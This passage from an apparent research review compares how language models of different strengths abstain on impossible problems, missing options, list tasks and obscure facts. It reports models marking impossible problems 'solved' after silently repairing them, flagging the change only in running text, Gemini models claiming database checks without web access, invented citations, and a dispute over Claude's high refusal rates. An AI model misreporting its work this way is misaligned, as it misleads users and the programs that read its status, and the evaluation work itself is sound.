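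The drop occurs "regardless of scale", as Tam and colleagues stress, but in all four families in the table, the score when "none" is right rises with every step up in size. Larger models also keep more of their original accuracy. The smallest Gemini 1.5 model keeps 39% of it and the largest 67%, while for Qwen2.5 the figures are 43% and 57%. This supports hypothesis (a), though part of the rise is probably just due to knowledge, since being sure that the right answer is missing requires knowing what it is.

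The version where "none" is wrong provides a check on hypothesis (b). Removing a wrong option should make a question slightly easier, but accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points for the models in the table. This suggests that models sometimes chose "none" even though the right answer was listed. The drop had no consistent relation to model size, and the two largest were 9.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 9.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

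Some differences between models have little to do with general ability. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both got 80.2% of the original questions right, but when "none" was the right answer, Haiku scored 20.6% and Gemma 38.5%. The wording of the option also mattered. Llama 3 8B correctly chose it 13% of the time when it read "Answer not found" and 32% when it read "None of the above".

Accuracy fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it tends to weigh the options, and one of them will always look best. Human students also do worse when "none of the above" is right. Tam and colleagues cite a classroom study in which the average score fell from 61% to 42%.

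They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind. Its accuracy when "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, but when "none" was wrong it fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Part of the gain came from the model choosing "none" more often, whether or not it was right. The average of the two scores still rose by about ten points.

The newest models in these studies date from early 2025, but tests that ask for every valid item, rather than a single choice, include models from 2026.

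### When the task asks for every valid item

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a lamp arrived late and broken, and that the shop charged for it twice. Delivery, faulty product and billing all apply. If the model returns only "billing", it has answered but left out two valid categories. A request for every valid item amounts to a separate decision about each candidate. Leaving out a valid item is over-refusal on that decision, and adding an invalid item is over-generation. An empty list would be over-refusal on all three categories.

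In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent frontier models on 195 long logic problems in Chinese, with 922 questions in total. Many of the questions ask for every case that a set of rules allows. The researchers got the correct answers by translating each problem into formal logic twice, independently, and running logic-solving software on both translations. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then sorted the tested models' wrong answers into nine types.

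Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors were either missed valid cases or added invalid ones. Six of the seven models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. These were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models rule out possibilities too early. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, where 23% of errors were missed valid cases and 27% were added invalid ones.

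GPT-5.6 Sol was also the most accurate model, with every question right on 77.6% of the problems. Claude Opus 5 was close behind at 74.2% but had the same imbalance as the weaker models, so the imbalance may not fade as models improve. Both leaders made fewer errors on questions with long answers than on questions with short ones, while GLM-5.3 was wrong 2.3 times as often when the answer was long. The ratios describe how each model's errors divide, not how often it errs, and they depend on how another model sorted those errors. The test included no small models, so the ratios also can't show whether smaller models have the opposite imbalance.

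*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does cover a wide range of model sizes, with a much simpler task. The researchers showed models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model listed every word that met the rule, and in the other it judged each word separately. They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen items that are valid) and recall (the share of valid items that the model chose). If five words meet the rule and a model lists three of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.75.

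| Model | F1 when listing | F1 when judging each word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Across this 24-fold range of size, listing improved but remained worse than judging. Chen and colleagues identify omission as the main error overall, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, also often invented items. Of the words it listed, 42% were not among the 15 it had seen, compared with 5% for the 7B version and 1% for the 14B. A small model that fails at a list may therefore be inventing items as well as omitting them, and both errors are different from stretching.

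Models often left words out of their lists but accepted them when asked about them one by one, which suggests that excess caution didn't cause those omissions. When the researchers asked for the rule as a short computer program instead of a list, the 3B, 7B and 14B models all reached an F1 of about 0.98 or higher. So omissions have the same effect as over-refusal, but they don't require a high decision threshold. A model can lose track of candidates, or stop too soon, while writing out the list in one go.

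Reasoning before answering helps with this. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when listing and 0.93 when judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. With reasoning on, their listing scores rose to 0.98 and 0.96, and the gap almost disappeared. But reasoning doesn't remove the tendency to leave cases out when there are many possibilities to track. On the far harder problems in *HyperLogic*, six of the seven models still mostly left cases out, even though all seven ran at their highest reasoning setting.

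Larger models again omit less where no mechanical rule exists. Chen and colleagues asked models for every word with a given meaning and compared the replies with WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. Recall rose from 23% for Qwen2.5 3B to 58% for the 72B version. This is the opposite of what hypothesis (b) predicts, at least for this partial form of over-refusal.

Omissions are also harder to catch afterwards. When the researchers planted errors in finished lists and asked models to review the lists, the models flagged extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In the shop, staff who see a broken lamp filed under "account access" can correct it at once, but if it is filed only under "billing", there is no wrong label for them to notice.

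## Problems that cannot be solved as stated

When the right option is missing from a list, a model can compare the request with the listed options. An impossible problem has no such list, so a model may have to do part of the calculation before the fault appears. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang studied this difficulty by testing 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each pair containing a solvable version and an impossible one.

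The pairs cover five kinds of problem, with six pairs of each. To make the impossible version, the researchers changed one value or assumption:

- A beam with two spans carries a load greater than the one that makes it collapse.
- A beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and a gauge reading contradicts the way the beam must move.
- A curved strip should snap from one shape to another, but it is too flat to snap.
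- A turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it bursts.
- A disk gripping a shaft supposedly stays tight after a spin test that would have loosened it.

Two independent solvers had to agree on every graded answer to within one part in a million. A third program, OpenSees, confirmed the flaws in the two beam problems and the strip problem.

The models had no tools and received an ordinary request to solve the problem, with no warning that it might be faulty. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer.

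### A beam and a contradictory gauge

In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long lies on the bed that can only push. It carries 130 kilonewtons near the middle and 510 kilonewtons towards the right end. The heavier load tips the beam, so the left 2.15 metres lift off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 mm. A gauge at that end reads 3.49 mm upward in the valid version and 2.84 mm downward in the impossible one. The two versions are otherwise identical, including the results to be calculated, such as the length of beam still touching the bed.

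Yang and Wang print four replies to the impossible version:

- OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out that the gauge contradicts it, and reported "cannot solve".
- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the mechanics. It then set the reading aside, solved the problem without it and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 wrote that a lifted end would show no movement or upward movement. It took the downward reading as proof that the end had stayed on the bed, and calculated its answers for a beam in full contact.
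- Haiku 4.5 used the reading as the true movement of the end and built its whole answer on it.

Only GPT-6-Astra's reply is a rejection. Fable 5.1 interpreted the problem just as well, but a program that reads the status would treat its reply like Haiku's.

### Solving skill and rejection

The table below gives the first set of runs. The models also attempted 25 separate valid problems of the same five kinds, as a measure of solving skill. "Stated the flaw" counts replies that included the actual fault, whatever status was reported. The last column gives Youden's J.

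| Model | Separate problems solved (of 25) | Impossible versions rejected (of 30) | Stated the flaw (of 30) | Valid versions rejected (of 30) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0.97 |
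| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 24 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | −0.13 |

Models that solved more problems generally rejected more impossible ones. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. This supports hypothesis (a), that stronger models decline more often when no valid answer exists.

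But skill leaves much of the difference in rejection rates unexplained. Five models solved between 13 and 19 of the separate problems, yet they rejected between 3 and 28 impossible versions. Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many impossible versions. Even on pairs whose valid version the model had solved, GPT-5.5 rejected 16 of 18 impossible versions, while Opus 4.8 rejected only 5 of 25. In a separate task that told models to look for mistakes, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each found the planted error in all 21 faulty worked solutions.

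Release date seems to matter as well as tier. Opus 5 rejected far more than Sonnet 5, as the claim predicts, but the newer Sonnet 5.5 rejected more than Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The maker may matter too, since all four OpenAI GPT models rejected at least 28, while Anthropic's models ranged from 2 to 30. However, models from different makers ran in different software with different built-in instructions, so comparisons between makers are rough.

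The results do not support hypothesis (b), that stronger models also decline more when a valid answer exists. None of the seven best solvers rejected a valid problem. Most of the wrong rejections came from gpt-oss-120b, the open model with the negative J. It solved no problems, and whenever it rejected one, valid or impossible, it cited only the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand. The other 13 models rejected impossible versions 279 times in total and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases.

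The best solvers did worse on simpler problems. Yang and Wang made 20 pairs of standard textbook problems, some with missing or contradictory data. The same seven models rejected between 8 and 18 of the 20 impossible versions. Of their 43 misses, 25 showed no sign that the model had checked the faulty part. On the harder set, none of their 13 misses were of this kind. A model may be more likely to run into a contradiction during a long calculation than in a routine problem, which it can finish without encountering the flaw. But the two sets contain different flaws, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

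### Missing the flaw and repairing it

A model may fail to reject an impossible problem because it never checks for the flaw, checks but draws the wrong conclusion, or notices the flaw and answers anyway. Weaker models mostly didn't check. Haiku 4.5 neither tested nor mentioned the flaw in 21 of the 30 impossible problems, and gpt-oss-120b did neither in 16. Sonnet 5 more often ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion, which it did 14 times, including on the gauge problem. Opus 4.8 failed in all three ways, leaving nine flaws unchecked, misjudging six, and stating eight while still reporting "solved". In five of those eight, it returned numbers for the state that can't exist.

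Among the more recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the problem in 12 of the 90 replies where they should have. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these 11 disregarded the contradictory gauge. In two, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam can carry, and in one, Fable 5.1 treated a fit as loose although the problem called it tight. The twelfth reply, from Opus 5, gave a number that does not match any possible state of the beam.

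An engineer who reads such a reply in full might find it more useful than a refusal, because gauges do go wrong and it is natural to ignore a reading that contradicts the mechanics. The harm comes when nobody reads the explanation. In 6 of the 11 repairs, the model also mentioned the change in the short "reason" field next to the status. In the other 5, it mentioned the change only in the running text, so a program that collects only the structured answer would miss it.

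Human readers can also miss a repair when the model doesn't mention it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes a question that begins by claiming that quenching and tempering, two different heat treatments for metal, are the same. The model answered the part about heat and phase changes without addressing the false claim, so a reader who didn't know better would come away believing it. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests models on false mathematical statements, has a separate label for replies that reach the correct result without explaining that the original statement was wrong.

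Models that answer an unanswerable question incorrectly may still point out the underlying problem. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that Claude did so in 70% of its incorrect answers, GPT in 60%, DeepSeek in 53%, Mistral in 47%, and Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, in 42%.

Repair resembles stretching, since the model takes the nearest solvable problem and treats it as the one the user asked. If repair counts as stretching, the mechanics results are evidence against hypothesis (c), which attributes stretching to smaller models. Across all 14 models, the raters found 17 repaired replies, and none came from Haiku 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. These two models seldom detected the flaws, which a model must do before it can work around them.

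### How far to trust the mechanics results

When Yang and Wang repeated part of the test about a day later, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible versions, down from 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions. The prompts, model identifier and software were the same. The researchers can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the identifier or whether Opus 5 varies more between runs than the earlier three suggested.

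This removed most of its lead over Opus 4.8, which rejected 9 this time. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 held up better. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 27 of 30, while Sonnet 5 rejected none of the 16 it attempted before a usage limit stopped the run, though six of those 16 calls ended without a reply. A difference of a few rejections in the table therefore means little, but the gap between Haiku 4.5 and the leading models is probably real.

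The set is also too narrow to rank models that score close together, with only thirty pairs from five kinds of problem. Of the 12 misses by the three recent models, 8 involve the same sort of gauge. The researchers chose some of the problem types because Sonnet 5 had failed early examples, which puts Sonnet 5 at a disadvantage. The response format also affects the results. Rejections rose sharply in three of four models when the status field offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the defect.

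A program counted the rejections by reading the status, so those counts don't depend on anyone's judgement. The explanations of the misses depend on how models judged the replies. GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 labelled them, and GPT-6-Astra settled disagreements. All three were among the models under test, although the researchers hid which model had written each reply. The two raters agreed well, but no human expert checked their labels. The claim about repairs is better supported than the rest, because the researchers also compared the returned numbers with the solutions of the corrected problems.

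### Little benefit from size in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about stronger models. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They tested 20 models, though some were base models or checkpoints from partway through post-training. The main comparison covers ten models from 2024.

Model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained. Averaged over all the datasets, Llama 3.1 405B abstained about as often as Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the highest averages, and Llama 3.1 8B was not far behind the large commercial models. This counts against hypothesis (a), at least if "stronger" means having more parameters.

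That average combines very different results. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on a set of medical ones. More accurate models abstained more on school arithmetic problems with the context removed, but less on questions about events after their training. These opposing trends may partly cancel out in the overall figure. The arithmetic set is the closest to the mechanics problems, and its results agree with Yang and Wang's.

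The effect of reasoning training was larger. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. One was DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and less on every dataset, including mathematics and science. Their accuracy on answerable questions improved, so the training had not simply failed.

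The researchers also varied how much s1.1 could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). With more room, it was more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models often made up the missing details and carried on. In other cases, they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, much as Opus 5 did when it noted a flaw and reported "solved". The researchers suspect that rewards for definite, correct answers cause this.

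AbstentionBench used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time. The reasoning result also rests mainly on two models that other groups had adapted from existing ones, and these models may not represent developers' own flagship models.

### What newer models show

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about reasoning training, but only for fairly small models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing.

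The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the reverse was true of the ordinary versions taken together. This difference is partly due to reasoning training improving performance on answerable questions, so it doesn't measure the loss in abstention alone. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose results the researchers analysed. The models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning text but kept writing. As in the mechanics test, many failures seem to happen after the model has found the problem.

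Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, found similar behaviour in six open models without special reasoning training. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting something essential. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, each declined about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. The other four declined far fewer. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, solved more of the valid problems than any other model in the test. In this test, neither a model's size nor its skill at solving problems predicted how often it declined unsolvable ones.

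Zoumpoulidi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, the classifier's prediction matched what Gemma wrote only 27% of the time. When the prompt allowed the model to say that a problem had no solution, they matched 76% of the time. Gemma's activations therefore seem to carry information about solvability that its replies often leave out. But the researchers trained the classifier on the correct labels, so the result shows only that this information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

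Specific training can matter more than size. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), Gemini 3 scored 90.8% overall, GPT-5.1 on a low setting scored 56.2%, and an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 32.4%. But after the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same kind of problems, it scored 78.6% overall and detected 87.5% of the unsolvable ones, a higher share than Gemini 3 or DeepSeek's much larger model. The commercial models may not have had such training.

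Recent models did poorly when impossible tasks came with pictures. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of rooms and objects and asked them to plan a robot's actions. The 6,069 instructions included putting a keyboard inside a cup and handing over a block without touching it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older budget model, did best, declining 39.0% of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined fewer, and Google's specialised robotics model declined only 16.5%.

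This result is the opposite of what hypothesis (a) predicts, but every instruction was one the robot should decline, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may just decline more readily in general. Some instructions were also less clearly impossible, such as a request for "my favorite drink" when several drinks are in view. A rule-based program wrote the instructions from scene descriptions by Sonnet 4.6, so a mistake in a description could mean that a supposedly impossible task was possible.

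*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports similar trouble with questions about images and documents. GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable questions in one of the paper's two sets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2%. Both were leading models when they came out in 2025.

### Why the studies disagree

The Llama comparison in AbstentionBench varies the number of parameters within one generation of models. Yang and Wang's strongest and weakest models also differ in age and post-training, and developers have not published the sizes of most of them. Both findings could be correct if newer training improves the detection of impossible problems and extra parameters alone do little.

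Newer training can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 rarely declined a robot's impossible instructions. The type of flaw probably matters too. In the mechanics problems, a correct calculation contradicts the problem statement, so a skilled solver has a good chance of finding the flaw by working normally. Calculation doesn't expose the flaw when a question depends on personal taste or a user asks for an object that isn't in the room. Solving skill would then help with some impossible tasks and hardly at all with others.

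Every mechanics prompt also listed "cannot solve" as an acceptable result, a mild hint that most everyday questions lack. Góral and colleagues' arithmetic problems showed that models can depend strongly on such permission.

Different scoring rules don't explain the disagreement, because applying AbstentionBench's rules to the mechanics problems would increase it. Under its broad definition of abstention, Opus 5's result in the first mechanics run would probably rise from 23 to 30 of the 30 impossible problems, and Opus 4.8's from 7 to 15.

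## Questions about facts the model does not know

A skilled solver can find the contradiction in an impossible mechanics problem by working through it, but a question about an obscure fact has a true answer and no contradiction to find. A model that never learned the answer can rely only on its own memory when choosing whether to guess or decline.

### Larger and more tuned models avoided fewer questions

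Early evidence suggested that stronger models decline to answer less often. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. Those with published sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. The set included base models and models trained with instruction tuning or human feedback.

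The tasks were addition, anagrams, rearranging text, science questions and geography. A typical geography question asked for the largest city within a given distance of a small town. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and sorted the models' replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They defined "prudence" as the share of replies that were correct or avoidant.

The tuned models gave more correct answers than the base models but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. After tuning, it gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but its prudence falls from 80% to 65%.

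Increasing model size did not fix this problem. The most powerful tuned model in each family was the most accurate, but its prudence was no better than that of the other tuned models, and sometimes worse. In a separate study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they considered difficult. Zhou and colleagues partly blame developers who tried to build models that are "never evasive".

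These results count against hypothesis (a), that stronger models decline more often when nothing valid exists, but less strongly than they first appear to. Some of the early models' avoidance was accidental, because the category included any text that didn't answer the question, and base models often produce such text by continuing the prompt. The base versions of Qwen benefited similarly on Góral and colleagues' impossible sums because they did not follow the instruction to pick a letter. The newest models in the comparison also date from 2023. In a later online document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempting tasks beyond their ability, though selected examples can't show how often this happens.

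### Different makers, different balances

By 2025 some models often declined to answer. That year Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters, so most refusals in these tests probably came from the models themselves. Both also used developer interfaces, and Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

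OpenAI's factual tests restricted tools such as web browsing, so the models had to rely on memory. The two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, according to the news site iAfrica. OpenAI thought this refusal rate limited the models' usefulness, and reported that their accuracy was still low on the questions they answered. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the Claude models, though they declined fewer questions.

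The low accuracy weakens OpenAI's complaint about usefulness. If the Claude models were often wrong on the questions they answered, they would presumably have done even worse on those they declined. In that case, users missed few correct answers because of the refusals.

The models split by company rather than by tier, with both OpenAI reasoning models on one side and both Claude models on the other. A company's models can change, though, since OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini.

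### Lottery numbers, basketball scores and share prices

A cleaner test of model tiers requires questions whose difficulty is known in advance. *The Future of Facts* uses public records from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. Closing values of the S&P 500 stock index get the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. Older records generally have less coverage than recent ones. The researchers sampled 100 market dates, 50 games and 40 draws from each year and asked three Gemini and three GPT models for the exact figures. A small Gemini model graded the replies and recorded refusals.

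| Model | Average share of facts stated correctly | How it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | More often as the facts became harder |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | Never |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | More often as the facts became harder |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | Often on the lottery |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | Mostly on the less-covered facts, above all the lottery |

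The Gemini models fit the claim about capability well. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined lottery questions most often, basketball questions less often and market questions least often, closely following how inaccurate it was on each. None of the Gemini models got more than a few lottery draws from before 2010 right, but Pro declined these questions while the two smaller models gave wrong numbers.

Gemini 3 Flash never declined, probably because it had a lower threshold for answering than Pro. A lack of knowledge can't explain it, because Flash knew almost as much as Pro. Pro also seems to have lost few correct answers by being cautious. It still stated slightly more facts correctly than Flash did, and Flash produced few correct answers that Pro had missed. This comparison gives little support to hypothesis (b), that stronger models also decline more when a valid answer exists, and is about as close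 as these factual tests come to checking it.

The GPT models show no such divide between tiers. All three declined, and the smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined most of the less-covered questions. That was sensible, because it got almost nothing right in any of the three sets. If anything, it should have declined more often, as it refused only some of the market and basketball questions. The researchers think its refusals were probably a deliberate choice in post-training. They argue that a small model can't store every fact its users may ask about, so it ought to decline instead of making something up.

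This caution disappeared when the researchers proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, instead of asking for the score. No model declined any of these questions, including Nano, whose judgements were no better than chance. Gemini models often claimed to have checked a database, although as far as the researchers know, the models had no web access. In one reply about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the proposed numbers, reasoning that such statements usually match the records they come from.

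The false proposals were close to the truth, changing a share index value by up to 2%, a basketball score by up to ten points, or two of the five main lottery numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 83% of them, Gemini 3 Flash 75% and Flash Lite 56%. For the GPT models, the figures were 64%, 54% and 29%. Smaller models were worse at rejecting these proposals, which roughly fits hypothesis (c), though weaker knowledge would produce much the same pattern.

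A further test with the weekly American music chart isolates the effect of how close a wrong answer is to the right one. The researchers asked models whether a certain song held a certain rank in a given week. The song was either a random one from the top ten or one that held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. Models rejected the song from a nearby week less often than the random song, and the gap was widest when it was only one week off. GPT 5.4 showed this tendency too, so small models aren't the only ones that accept related but wrong facts.

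### Fewer invented claims from stronger models

Most people ask a model an open question, then follow up on the reply. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medicine and programming. Another language model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation. The models had to support their factual claims with citations, except in programming, where citations are uncommon.

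A program then extracted individual claims from the replies, searched the web for the cited sources and read them in full where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist, the citation details were wrong, or the source didn't fully support the claim. For example, one reply correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the benchmark's questions as time-sensitive, whereas those questions must have answers that don't change over time. Admissions of ignorance did not count as hallucinations.

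In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that failed the check. In programming, it is the share of replies that contained something invented, such as a software package or function that doesn't exist. The models below had no web access.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
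| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% | 48.3% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |

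The average rate falls with each step up in tier in all three families. Most of the improvement is in law and programming. In research and medicine, even the best of these models failed on more than four in five claims, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini in medicine.

Most failures involved a detail that the cited source didn't support, even when the source was real, so these high rates don't mean that four in five claims were false. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got the citation itself wrong for 38.6% of claims and failed to match the source's content for 83.9%. A claim could fail in either way or both. With web search, the two figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. Many of the failures therefore came from having to recall the contents of papers from memory. The checking program was also imperfect, agreeing with human judges on whether the content matched for about 88% of some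 120 claims.

The results show that smaller models make more unsupported claims, but not that stronger models decline more, because a model can lower its rate of such claims either by knowing more or by leaving out what it doesn't know. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ravichander and others, in which larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that call for a response, but not necessarily on tasks that call for a refusal.

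Extra reasoning helped some models and not others. Turning it on lowered GPT-5's average rate of unsupported claims from 71.8% to 64.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary versions scored about the same (76.8% and 75.8%). Raising Opus 4.5's effort from low to high barely changed its rate on legal questions, but the number of claims the program could extract from its replies rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the total number of unsupported claims also rose.

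Errors could also recur within a conversation. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect citations in models' first replies to a research question appeared again later. A made-up source becomes part of the input the model uses to write its next reply.

### Why obscure topics cause more invention than made-up ones

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models decline and when they invent answers. Some were about real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same templates but named paintings and papers that don't exist. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items and more likely to invent answers about the obscure ones.

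This might seem surprising, since an obscure question has a true answer. The researchers suggest that the model can more easily treat a made-up title as unknown because it has left no consistent trace in the training data. A real but obscure painting may have appeared there a few times, giving the model some associations with the artist or the gallery and a small chance of guessing correctly. That chance makes guessing worthwhile when the scoring system doesn't penalise errors.

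Training experiments in *The Future of Facts* make this explanation more plausible. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a drug that cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact. The models learned to confirm the correct answer before they could produce it themselves. Similarly, an obscure painting may be familiar enough to a model that a question about its size seems answerable, even though the model can't recall the size.

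The link is a conjecture, because neither study measured how familiar the models were with the paintings and papers. If it is right, a test made only of fictional things will overstate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. People ask about minor papers and local artists far more often than about things that don't exist.

Reasoning again had mixed effects on these short questions. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models declined less often with reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention therefore doesn't hold for every model. All the models also declined more on the short questions than in long conversations, where a reply has room for many claims and can easily include a doubtful one.

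### Why Haiku does best on one test and worst on another

Haiku had the highest hallucination rate of the three Claude models on *HalluHard*, but the lowest of any model in the first AA-Omniscience results, which Jackson and colleagues announced in November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% (the announcement also gives 28%), compared with 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's.

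AA-Omniscience and *HalluHard* both report a hallucination rate, but they treat declined questions differently. Declining a question lowers the rate on AA-Omniscience. *HalluHard* divides failed claims by the claims a model made, so declined questions don't enter the calculation. The same replies can rank models in opposite orders under these two definitions, as the AA-Omniscience results show.

Opus had a net score of 4.8. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Except for the two hallucination rates and Haiku's share of right answers, the figures in the table below are calculated from the published scores.

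| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.1 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16 | 36 |
| Wrong | 22 | 31 |
| Declined or partly right | 62 | 33 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not right) | 26% | 48% |
| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | 58% | 46% |

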